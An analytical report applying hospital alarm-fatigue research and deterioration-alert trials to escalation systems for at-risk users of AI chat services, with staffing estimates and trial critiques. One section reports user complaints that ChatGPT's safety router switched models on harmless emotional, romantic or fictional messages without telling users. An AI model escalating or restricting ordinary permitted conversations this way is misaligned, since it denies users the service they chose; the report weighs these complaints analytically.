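Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half of them in intensive care and half on the ward. They timed how long nurses took to come to the room, or look through its window, after a potentially critical alarm. They then compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The ward results were as follows:

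| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Average from the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Nurses' median response time was slightly shorter in the group with the most alarms than in the group with the fewest, but the slowest quarter of responses in the high-alarm group took nearly an hour or longer. An average would hide these delays, so a chat service should also track its slowest responses.

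The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. A nurse with a very sick patient next door would be slow to answer however many alarms she had heard. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of them.

The same group's larger study filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients and did adjust for such factors. After that adjustment, the number of recent alarms needing no action made no difference to response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses took 1.2 minutes to answer alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to answer others. They were also slower when the child's family was in the room, perhaps because a parent could call for help.

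Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in that study needed action. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded to those 50 in under a minute on average. These nurses seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered. But with so few important alarms, the study could easily have missed an occasional serious failure.

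The effect is clearer for alerts in medical records. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that relationship is causal, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept only 14% at four, so adding the fourth would slightly reduce the total accepted, from 0.60 to 0.56 per visit.

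Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually tired of six newly introduced reminders, but they cite another study in which responses to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Cutting uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing how an alert looks might help if people have gradually stopped noticing it.

Much of the other research relies on self-reports from staff. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that 16 used questionnaires, while only six observed behaviour or measured it directly. Self-reports may not reflect how staff respond to alarms, because a nurse may feel exhausted by alarms and still answer the important ones.

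### Evidence of harm

Alarm fatigue has probably contributed to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over about three and a half years. The Food and Drug Administration's database had more than 560 over four years. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, notes that hospitals underreport such events. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor in the Joint Commission's cases, but not the only one, so these totals don't measure deaths from fatigue alone.

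By contrast, slow responses did not endanger any of the 100 patients in the larger filmed study, according to HealthDay. This does not contradict the death reports, because finding no harm in 100 patients only rules out a harm rate above about 3%.

Showing that reducing alarms prevents harm is even harder. MedTech Intelligence describes a research review that found few studies testing whether changing the number of alarms affects patients. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, similarly warn against assuming that staff in quieter units watch patients better. A hospital that halves its alarms has made the ward more pleasant, but it still needs to check how quickly staff reach deteriorating patients.

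### Reviewers, parents and contacts

Human reviewers, parents and trusted contacts can all start to ignore alerts if too many are false. An AI model can handle its ten-thousandth false escalation of the day as well as its first, so false alarms that go only to a model add expense and delay but don't make anyone less attentive.

Suppose the service in the worked example gets a better detector, with 99.9% specificity and the same 90% sensitivity. It would flag about 2,350 of the service's million users a week. Reviewing one conversation per flagged user, at an assumed ten minutes each, would take about 390 hours a week, or ten full-time reviewers. This staffing estimate depends heavily on the assumed review time.

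| Detector | Users flagged per week | Staff at 2 minutes each | Staff at 10 minutes each | Staff at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 99% specificity | 11,335 | 9 | 47 | 142 |
| Original with a higher threshold, 99.9% specificity | 2,045 | 2 | 9 | 26 |
| Better detector, 99.9% specificity | 2,349 | 2 | 10 | 29 |

At ten reviewers per million users, a service with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would need about 9,000. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so it probably sends them a much smaller share of conversations or has them spend much less time on each.

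The better detector also gives reviewers more true cases to read. Someone who reads 48 conversations a day would find about six true cases with the original detector and 28 with the better one. That should make it easier to stay alert, but it also means reading many more conversations with people in serious distress. Michels and colleagues include emotional strain in their definition of alarm fatigue and note that too many true alarms can also cause it. A service may therefore need to limit how long anyone does this work, even when most flags are right.

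Parents and contacts get far fewer alerts, but each false one may damage their trust more. If a harmless teenager had an independent 1% chance of a false flag each week, and every flag led to an alert, the parents would have a 41% chance of getting at least one false alert in a year. If reviewers stopped 95% of false flags, that chance would fall to about 2.6%.

However, some families will get more false flags than others. A teenager who writes horror stories might trigger the system every week, much as one patient produced nearly half of the alarms that Drew and colleagues reviewed. The teenager's parents could learn to ignore alerts even if the average family never gets one.

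A nurse can check an alarm by looking at the patient, but a trusted contact gets only a short message, without the conversation that prompted it. The contact can only ask the user, who may say that everything is fine. In laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was valid. Giving contacts more detail would help them judge an alert but would directly reduce the user's privacy.

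### What false escalations cost users

False escalations also affect users, even when no other person sees the conversation. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025, many paying subscribers objected that it replaced the model they had chosen. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, reports that users couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had acted. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

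Users also thought it reacted to the wrong things. The Decoder describes one user's tests, in which harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's own awareness often triggered a switch. In OpenAI's public question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1, users gave examples such as complaints about work, romantic language and fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The Decoder reports that the session drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical.

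Users also complained about the tone of the replies. Many had found GPT-4o warm and consistent, and some compared newer models to a therapist trying too hard to keep their distance. Some neurodivergent users had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, and unexpected changes of model disrupted this, so a needless switch did them more harm than a few seconds' delay.

These complaints don't show how often the router was wrong, because people who post on OpenAI's subreddit use ChatGPT heavily and notice model changes that most users wouldn't. But even if the router wrongly switched only 1% of harmless users each week, as in the worked example, that would be about nine million of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

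There is still a good case for the router. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* connects it to lawsuits alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT offered to help a teenager write a suicide note. In ratings that OpenAI published, clinicians also favoured the new GPT-5 over GPT-4o. Some of what users experienced as coldness may have been the improvement itself, since a model that mirrors a user's mood can reinforce despair or delusion.

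An opt-out for paying customers, which some users requested, would remove much of this protection because the people keenest to keep GPT-4o probably include some who had become emotionally dependent on it. A safer option would be to let users mark a conversation as fiction, while the detector still checks for signs that the story is about the user. The service could also raise the threshold for switching. Under the rule that weighs the harm of needless switches against the harm of missed ones, a threshold of 1% should rise to about 3% if a needless switch is three times as bad as assumed.

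A more serious problem would be users hiding their distress after ChatGPT reroutes or warns them. The reports on these complaints contain no evidence on whether this happens. One Reddit user objected that the router denied service to people who "want to vent/unmask in chat", so it is plausible that some would stop confiding in ChatGPT. Others might say more if the new model replied better.

A service would struggle to tell from its own logs why a user stopped mentioning suicide after switching to a more capable model. The user may feel better, or may have learned which words to avoid. The service would need to ask users directly, preferably through independent researchers who could promise not to pass on their answers except in an emergency.

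### Reducing false alarms

Checking flags a second time before alerting a person is probably the most useful remedy. If a language model screened the flags in the worked example with the accuracy assumed earlier for human reviewers, people would read 1,714 conversations a week instead of 11,335, which would take seven full-time staff instead of 47. Users should at least keep the stronger model when the second check discards their flags, because some of these users are at risk.

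The second check works best if it uses information that the first detector ignored. Monitors in Drew and colleagues' study collected seven views of the heart's electrical activity but displayed only two. In 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven clearly showed a heartbeat. A chat service could similarly score single messages first and have the second check read the whole conversation.

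Delaying alarms can remove those that would soon have stopped by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. But the right delay depends on the danger. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms. They considered a 30-second wait too long, because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest.

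In a chat, the model can use the delay to ask what the user meant. If someone writes "I'm done", a follow-up question might reveal that they have finished their essay. Asking first suits ambiguous messages and alerts to relatives. Waiting is a bad idea after a clear statement of intent, because the user might close the window before sending another message.

Fairly good evidence supports grouping repeated alarms. In the primary care study, more than a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. They suggest sounding an alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops.

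A chat service could keep one open case for each user and add new flags to it. It should alert the reviewer again if the user mentions a method or time for suicide, or if the risk score rises sharply. Otherwise, the reviewer could miss a message showing that a long period of sadness has become an emergency.

Tiered systems reserve the loudest alert for the most urgent cases. The nurses' quick response to potentially lethal rhythms suggests that staff pay attention to what kind of alarm is sounding. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that tiered alerts have proved feasible in single-site studies, as have systems that learn which alerts a clinician tends to ignore and then hide those alerts. But if reviewers wrongly dismiss indirect signs of suicide risk, a system that learns from those dismissals will stop showing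 such signs.

The same problem arises when a service removes alarms that nobody acts on. Bonafide and colleagues counted an alarm as needing action if staff should have responded, even when they didn't, and a chat service should use the same definition. It can have experts read a sample of the dismissed flags before turning off any category of flag.

Removing even well-chosen alarms may have little effect. The San Francisco hospital silenced alarms for a slow ventricular rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment. This should remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that new default settings and staff training weren't enough to reduce alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit.

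Telling users about a switch would answer the complaint about secrecy, though it won't reduce false escalations. By the time of the Reddit session, some ChatGPT replies were labeled as retried with another model, and users were still angry. A label that names the model without giving a reason probably isn't enough. It would be better to add a short explanation and a button for reporting mistakes, which would also give the service examples of false alarms. The service shouldn't treat every report as correct, because someone at risk may also insist that they are fine.

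### When a quieter alert gets less response

Making alerts less intrusive can also make people less likely to act. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the system randomly assigned the visit to either a notice in the patient's summary panel or the same notice with a pop-up that interrupted the clinician.

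| | Pop-up and notice | Notice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Records contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up increased the share of visits with a recorded assessment about sixfold. A year earlier, before either alert existed, the rate in the same clinics for patients with similar predicted risk was 8%. The notice alone therefore did no better than no alert, and possibly worse, although the comparison with the previous year wasn't randomised.

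Clinicians who saw the pop-up often said they would assess the patient and then recorded no assessment. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have clicked just to close the pop-up. A service that counts clicks as responses could badly overestimate how many people its alerts help.

The trial doesn't show whether the pop-up prevented suicide attempts. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group within 30 days, and the trial was too small to detect a difference in attempts. The risk model's average prediction of about 3.3% implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Medical records miss some attempts, but the model's probabilities were probably still much too high for these clinics.

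The trial also does not show how clinicians would respond to frequent pop-ups. The 71 clinicians each saw about four in six months on average, whereas those in the primary care study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. The pop-ups worked at Vanderbilt when they were rare, but they might lose much of their effect if clinicians saw one at every visit.

A chat service could interrupt reviewers with an alert for its most urgent flags and put the rest in an ordinary queue. It would then need to measure how often reviewers open and act on the queued cases. If reviewers open only 4% of them, the queue gives the users in those cases almost no protection, however few false alarms it causes.

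## What hospital trials show about escalation and outcomes

Staff can act on every alert without improving patients' outcomes. Hospital researchers have tested the whole process, from warning signs to patient survival. Most of their randomised trials found no clear effect on deaths, but two of the largest studies found substantial reductions.

### Trials that found little

MERIT was the first randomised trial of medical emergency teams, a type of rapid response team. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. The 12 hospitals spent four months teaching staff when to call the team, using lectures, posters and a list of the calling criteria on every ID badge. The investigators then compared the two groups' outcomes over six months.

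Staff at the hospitals with teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.86 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Staff often didn't call the team when they should have. They had called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. That figure leaves out patients who met the criteria and recovered on the ward, so the overall rate could be higher or lower.

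Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, explain that the trial was also too small. Its planners expected 18 hospitals to give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in the combined rate. The events were much rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals, and the investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

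Deaths are even rarer among children. The EPOCH trial (2018) tested a bedside early warning score for children at 21 hospitals in seven countries, with 144,539 patients. HCPLive's *Bedside Pediatric Early Warning System Does Not Reduce All-Cause Mortality* reports 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges at hospitals using the score and 1.56 at the others. After adjustment, the odds of death were almost identical (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.69).

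The trial's protocol, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, explains that the planners counted deaths from any cause because this outcome is objective and doesn't depend on which patients have a do-not-resuscitate order. But there were only about 250 deaths to compare, including some that no warning could have prevented. Christopher Parshuram, who led the trial, thinks mortality was too low for an effect to show.

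The score may have got children to intensive care sooner. There were 0.50 late admissions per 1,000 patient-days with the score and 0.84 without it, and the adjusted rate was 23% lower (interval 3% to 39%). The result is uncertain because the interval for the unadjusted difference in rates runs from 0.73 fewer to 0.05 more, which includes no difference.

Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis are useful to compare because they used the same automated alert on eight medical wards, but the second had a stronger response to it. In the first, *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) matched the wards in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive alerts. During 2011, software paged the charge nurse on those wards, who was supposed to assess the patient and contact the doctor or the rapid response team. On the other four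 wards, the software recorded the alerts but didn't send them, so the researchers could compare patients who had reached the same threshold.

Of the 1,194 patients whose alerts went to a nurse, 10.6% died, compared with 10.1% of the 1,159 whose alerts stayed hidden. Transfers to intensive care were also similar, at 16% and 14%. Bailey and colleagues didn't check whether the nurses made the calls, so the two groups may have received nearly the same care.

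*A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested sending alerts to a rapid response nurse who had no other clinical duties and was told to respond within 20 minutes. When an alert fired for any of the 571 patients, a computer randomly decided whether to send it to the nurse or hide it. Among patients whose alerts were sent, 7.3% died and 17.8% were transferred to intensive care, compared with 7.7% and 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. But patients whose alerts were sent had shorter hospital stays, averaging 8.4 days instead of 9.4.

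This trial was far too small to measure an effect on deaths. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 6,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% relative fall from a death rate of 7.7%. The same staff also treated both groups, so anything they learned from the alerts could have helped patients whose alerts stayed hidden.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* describes a switch from paper charts to an electronic system. Among patients with raised scores, the hazard ratio for death, which compares how quickly deaths occurred, was 0.96 (0.68 to 1.36). Gazmuri and colleagues cite a 2021 Cochrane review that concluded early warning and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned admissions to intensive care. *Effects of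 Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automated ward alerts, but its search ended in April 2024, two months before the results of the large CONCERN trial appeared.

### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente piloted the system at the two hospitals that agreed on an 8% alert threshold, then extended it to its other 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the effect.

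To limit alarm fatigue, Kaiser didn't show the scores to ward staff. Specially trained nurses monitored the alerts remotely, and there was about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. When a patient's score reached the threshold, a remote nurse reviewed the patient's records and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then followed the case to make sure staff kept to the programme's standards. Rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

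Because the hospitals joined at different times, Escobar and colleagues could compare 15,487 hospital stays that triggered an alert with 28,462 that would have triggered one if the system had been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the first group died, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for severity of illness, hospital and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower (10% to 22%) in the first group. These patients also went to intensive care less often and left hospital sooner.

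Kaiser didn't randomly assign patients, however. It randomised the order in which the first three hospitals got the alerts, but scheduled the other 16 for practical reasons. Escobar and colleagues also found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes to care directives, so if the alerts saved lives, it isn't clear what staff did differently. The researchers say they can't rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

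The results for patients who never reached the threshold help to test that possibility. If care had improved for everyone, these patients should have benefited too, but their adjusted risk of death was only 3% lower, with an interval from 7% lower to 2% higher. This makes a general improvement less likely. Staff may still have changed how they treated very sick patients, and the training could have caused that change as much as the alerts.

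### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour as a warning sign. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes than the rules require, sometimes before the vital signs change much. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses the frequency and timing of these checks to produce an hourly risk score.

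*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. In half of the units, chosen at random, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list. The icon didn't interrupt them, and the hospitals' rules for calling for help stayed the same. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and its final results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

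In-hospital death rates were 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower (22% to 47%). The average stay fell from 7.2 days to 6.6, or about 9%. The preprint's abstract gives 11.2%, which doesn't match its adjusted ratio of 0.914. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 25% (9% to 43%), and cardiac arrests did not differ significantly.

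This is a surprisingly large effect for a coloured icon, especially since the non-interrupting notice in the Vanderbilt suicide-screening trial got almost no response. Some of it may come from how the researchers counted deaths. According to the preprint, they followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who unexpectedly moved to intensive care and later died there would count as a transfer, not a death. Since the score increased transfers, it would have reduced the number of deaths counted even if it had saved nobody.

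The adjusted ratios allow a rough estimate of the size of this problem. They imply that the units using the score had about 100 more transfers and 100 fewer deaths than they would have had without it. In Churpek and colleagues' study of delayed transfers, between a quarter and a third of the patients died. If the same proportion of these extra transferred patients died, the method of counting would explain 25 to 33 of the 100 fewer deaths. The remaining benefit would still be substantial, but smaller than 36%.

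The exclusion rule could also have made the score look better. The researchers left out anyone who received a do-not-resuscitate order before a serious event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss end-of-life care sooner, more dying patients would have been excluded from the group with the score. This may not have happened, but EPOCH avoided the problem by counting every death.

The raw death rates also exaggerate the benefit because, by chance, the group without the score had 12 intensive care units and the group with it had nine. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for this in their main analysis, but NEJM Journal Watch's figure of one death prevented for every 250 patients matches the raw rates.

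CONCERN is still stronger evidence than the Kaiser study on whether the score itself caused the improvement, because it used random assignment. A reanalysis that counted every death within 30 days, including deaths after a transfer or a do-not-resuscitate order, would show how much of the benefit remains.

### Comparing patients on either side of a cut-off

A hospital that can't run a randomised trial may be able to learn something from its alert threshold. At Stanford Hospital, software calculated each patient's Epic Deterioration Index every 15 minutes and alerted the nurse and doctor when the index reached 65. The alert prompted them to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes, but didn't require any particular treatment.

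*Regression discontinuity* estimates an alert's effect by comparing patients whose risk scores peak just above the alert threshold with patients whose scores peak just below it. A patient who peaks at 65.2 triggers an alert and one who peaks at 64.8 doesn't, but the first is hardly any sicker. A slightly different blood pressure reading could have put either of them on the other side, so which one triggers the alert is nearly random. Comparing all patients who had alerts with all those who didn't would make the alert look harmful, because patients with high scores are sicker.

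The researcher plots how often a bad outcome occurred at each score, then fits one line to the patients just below the cut-off and another to those just above it. Both lines are extended to exactly 65, and the gap between them is the estimated effect:

effect = risk at 65 on the line from above − risk at 65 on the line from below.

If the line from below the alert threshold reaches a risk of 35% and the line from above it starts at 25% (both figures are invented), the alert reduced the risk by 10 percentage points.

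*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold of 65 in four Stanford units. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. The alert reduced escalations of care (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Deaths were 0.4 points lower, but the confidence interval ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 higher, so it is unclear whether the alert saved lives. Adding deaths to the combined outcome lowered the estimated reduction to 7.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

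The result depends partly on the *bandwidth*, which is how far a patient's score can be from 65 and still be included in the analysis. Widening it brings in more patients, but they are less similar and the estimate relies more on the straight lines being right. A standard procedure gave a bandwidth of 6.09 points and a reduction of 11.9 percentage points. Gallo and colleagues thought an outlier had distorted that bandwidth, so they used 7 points, which gave the slightly smaller estimate. The alert looked beneficial at every bandwidth they tried from 1 to 15, but beyond 9 points the confidence interval included zero.

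The study also included a placebo test on patients whose scores the software had calculated without alerting anyone, either before the programme began or on other wards. A gap at 65 among these patients would have to come from something other than the alert. The estimate was 2.7 points higher above the cut-off, with an interval from 3.7 lower to 9.1 higher, so there was no sign of a false benefit. This is reassuring, but the test used a bandwidth of 10.9 points, at which the main result is itself uncertain. Age and existing illnesses didn't jump at 65 either.

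Stanford chose 65 because, in an earlier check on its own patients, precision and sensitivity were both 20% at that score. This helps the analysis because if doctors had already been using 65 to decide when to start another treatment, the estimate of the alert's effect would have included that treatment's effect. But the estimate applies only to patients with scores near 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert might add nothing for patients with much higher scores, who are obviously ill, or for those with much lower scores, who are rarely in danger.

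### What a transfer to intensive care means

In the Stanford study, fewer transfers to intensive care counted as a success. In CONCERN, Rossetti and colleagues interpreted more transfers as a sign that staff had acted in time. Both interpretations are reasonable, because a transfer can mean either that ward care failed or that someone noticed the danger early.

The number of transfers to intensive care doesn't by itself show whether an alert helped patients. Suppose one patient is transferred on Monday when her blood pressure starts to fall, and another on Tuesday night after a cardiac arrest. An alert that got the second patient there a day earlier might save his life, but the total would still be two. The total could also rise because an alert made doctors nervous and they transferred patients who would have recovered on the ward.

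Kollef and colleagues similarly came to see their own trial's main outcome, transfers to intensive care, as problematic, because intensive care can be a "soft landing" for a patient with an alert. EPOCH's measure of late admissions is better because it separates timely transfers from delayed ones. Calls to the rapid response team are just as ambiguous. In MERIT, more calls meant that staff were using the new system, but at Stanford a call was one of the bad outcomes the alert was meant to prevent.

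Deaths within a fixed period are much easier to interpret. Kollef and colleagues recommended counting all deaths within 30 days, and Escobar and colleagues later used that measure. Counting only deaths in hospital can be misleading if the system also shortens stays, because some patients may die after going home.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies on deaths and transfers. A ratio below 1 means fewer events with the system. The table includes risk, odds and hazard ratios, which are similar when events are rare. The ratios for MERIT and Bailey and colleagues are calculated from the published counts or rates.

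| Study | What it tested | Deaths | Transfers to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | Emergency teams | 0.90, not significant (unexpected deaths only) | 0.90, not significant |
| EPOCH | Children's early warning score | 1.01 (0.61–1.69) | 0.77 (0.61–0.97) for late admissions |
| Bailey and colleagues | Alert to the charge nurse | 1.05 (0.83–1.34) | 1.12 (0.93–1.36) |
| Kollef and colleagues | Alert to the rapid response nurse | 0.95 (0.51–1.76) | 0.97 (0.64–1.49) |
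| Gallo and colleagues | Alert to the nurse and doctor | 0.4 points lower (6.4 lower to 5.6 higher) | 7.5 points lower (16.7 lower to 1.6 higher) |
| Escobar and colleagues | Alerts screened by remote nurses | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |
| CONCERN | Score based on nurses' records | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

Good evidence shows that rare outcomes explain much of the disagreement. The intervals for deaths in EPOCH and both St. Louis trials include 0.84, the ratio that Escobar and colleagues found at Kaiser. These trials were too small to detect an effect of that size, so they don't contradict the Kaiser result. They do make an effect as large as CONCERN's look unlikely for the alert that Bailey and colleagues tested.

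There is also direct evidence that patients without the new system did better over time. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly from the baseline period when the investigators combined both groups of hospitals. Explanations for any improvement in the control hospitals are conjecture. Chrysochoou and Gunn suggest that staff there had read about emergency teams, or that the hospitals' cardiac arrest teams already did much the same work. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, the control hospitals had agreed to leave those teams unchanged, and nobody publicised the study there. In St. Louis, calls to the rapid response team on the study wards rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012, so even patients with hidden alerts had a busy team available.

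Without a control group, improvement over time can also make an intervention look more effective than it was. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two British ward areas before and after the introduction of automated alerts. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Holmes and colleagues later reanalysed 3,787 of these patients, adjusting for differences in age, ward and initial score, and estimated mortality at 4.99% before and 4.85% after, almost no change. The reanalysis excluded patients without a complete score on admission, so some of the original fall may have been real.

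Weak detectors are a less convincing explanation. The St. Louis system caught 41% of transfers to intensive care, and 15% of its alerts were right. Kaiser's model wasn't much better, catching 49% of deteriorations. Stanford's caught only 20% but still seemed to reduce escalations. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies defined deterioration differently.

Low sensitivity can't explain the St. Louis results, because both trials compared only patients who had triggered an alert, which excluded any patients the alerts missed. False alarms could still have hidden a benefit, since most of the patients compared were never going to deteriorate and an alert couldn't help them much.

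Sensitivity matters more for MERIT because it counted events among all admissions. Its criteria were extreme, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90. The invented surgical patient with a NEWS2 score of 6 would have met none of them unless a nurse was seriously worried. Edelson and colleagues showed that more accurate scores exist, but no trial here randomly assigned hospitals to better or worse detectors while keeping the response the same.

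It is well established that staff don't act on many alerts, but less clear that this is why the trials failed. MERIT's 30% is the best-known example. Escobar and colleagues describe a hospital study of an automated NEWS that found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. Nurses in that study largely ignored the score. Even in the trial by Kollef and colleagues, the rapid response nurse called the patient's own doctor in only 29% of cases with an alert, compared with 20% when the alert was hidden. The link between delayed calls and higher mortality suggests that inaction does harm.

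Some observational studies found better results where staff called the emergency team more often or had longer to get used to the system. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower long-term mortality at one hospital. That hospital had 12 months of preparation and 48.7 team calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) links teams to fewer deaths in metropolitan hospitals in Victoria, Australia, after two years of service. At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, software called the team automatically. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports that this shortened the delay and was followed by better outcomes on the wards.

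These studies fit the idea that MERIT's teams had too few calls and too little time, but hospitals that put more effort into a team may also improve in other ways. CONCERN fits the idea less well, because it had the largest effect without requiring anyone to act.

The last possibility is that the response itself adds little, which for AI services would mean an escalation gain close to zero. The St. Louis trials give this some support. When Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to the rapid response nurse, more patients had their oxygen levels monitored (7.0% versus 2.1%), but there was no significant increase in fluids, oxygen support or drugs to raise blood pressure. Fewer patients started new antibiotics (32% versus 42%), for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Half of the alerts that preceded a transfer to intensive care came at least 27 hours before it, so late warnings weren't the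 obvious problem.

Bailey and colleagues suggest that nurses may have learned nothing new from the alert. That is plausible for patients who were already visibly ill, but the trial didn't record what the nurses knew before the page arrived. The Kaiser result also calls for caution, because deaths fell without any measurable change in treatment. Either the researchers' measures missed the care that mattered, or something besides the alerts reduced the deaths.

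*Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* is the protocol for a planned London trial that will randomly assign 200 patients to monitors that either send alerts or don't. Both groups will wear the same sensors, so any difference should come from the alerts and how staff respond to them. The trial is much too small to show an effect on deaths. It also won't show which response works best, because that would require sending alerts for every patient and randomly varying the response.

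## Testing whether an AI escalation system changes outcomes

No AI company has published a trial of escalation comparable to the hospital trials. Most published tests evaluate only the detector or the reply, but a user may be no safer even after a correct flag and a good reply.

### A ladder of outcomes

Evidence that escalation works can reach any of four levels, and each is harder to measure than the one before.

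| Level | Question | Published AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Was the flagged user really at risk? | Several studies, many with simulated users |
| Response | Was the reply better after escalation? | Several studies, mostly with simulated or specially chosen conversations |
| Behaviour | Did the user do something different, such as calling a helpline, contacting a friend or leaving? | A few trials of automated messages, none of switching to another model |
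| Harm | Did fewer people get hurt or die? | None |

A system that succeeds at one level often fails at the next. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

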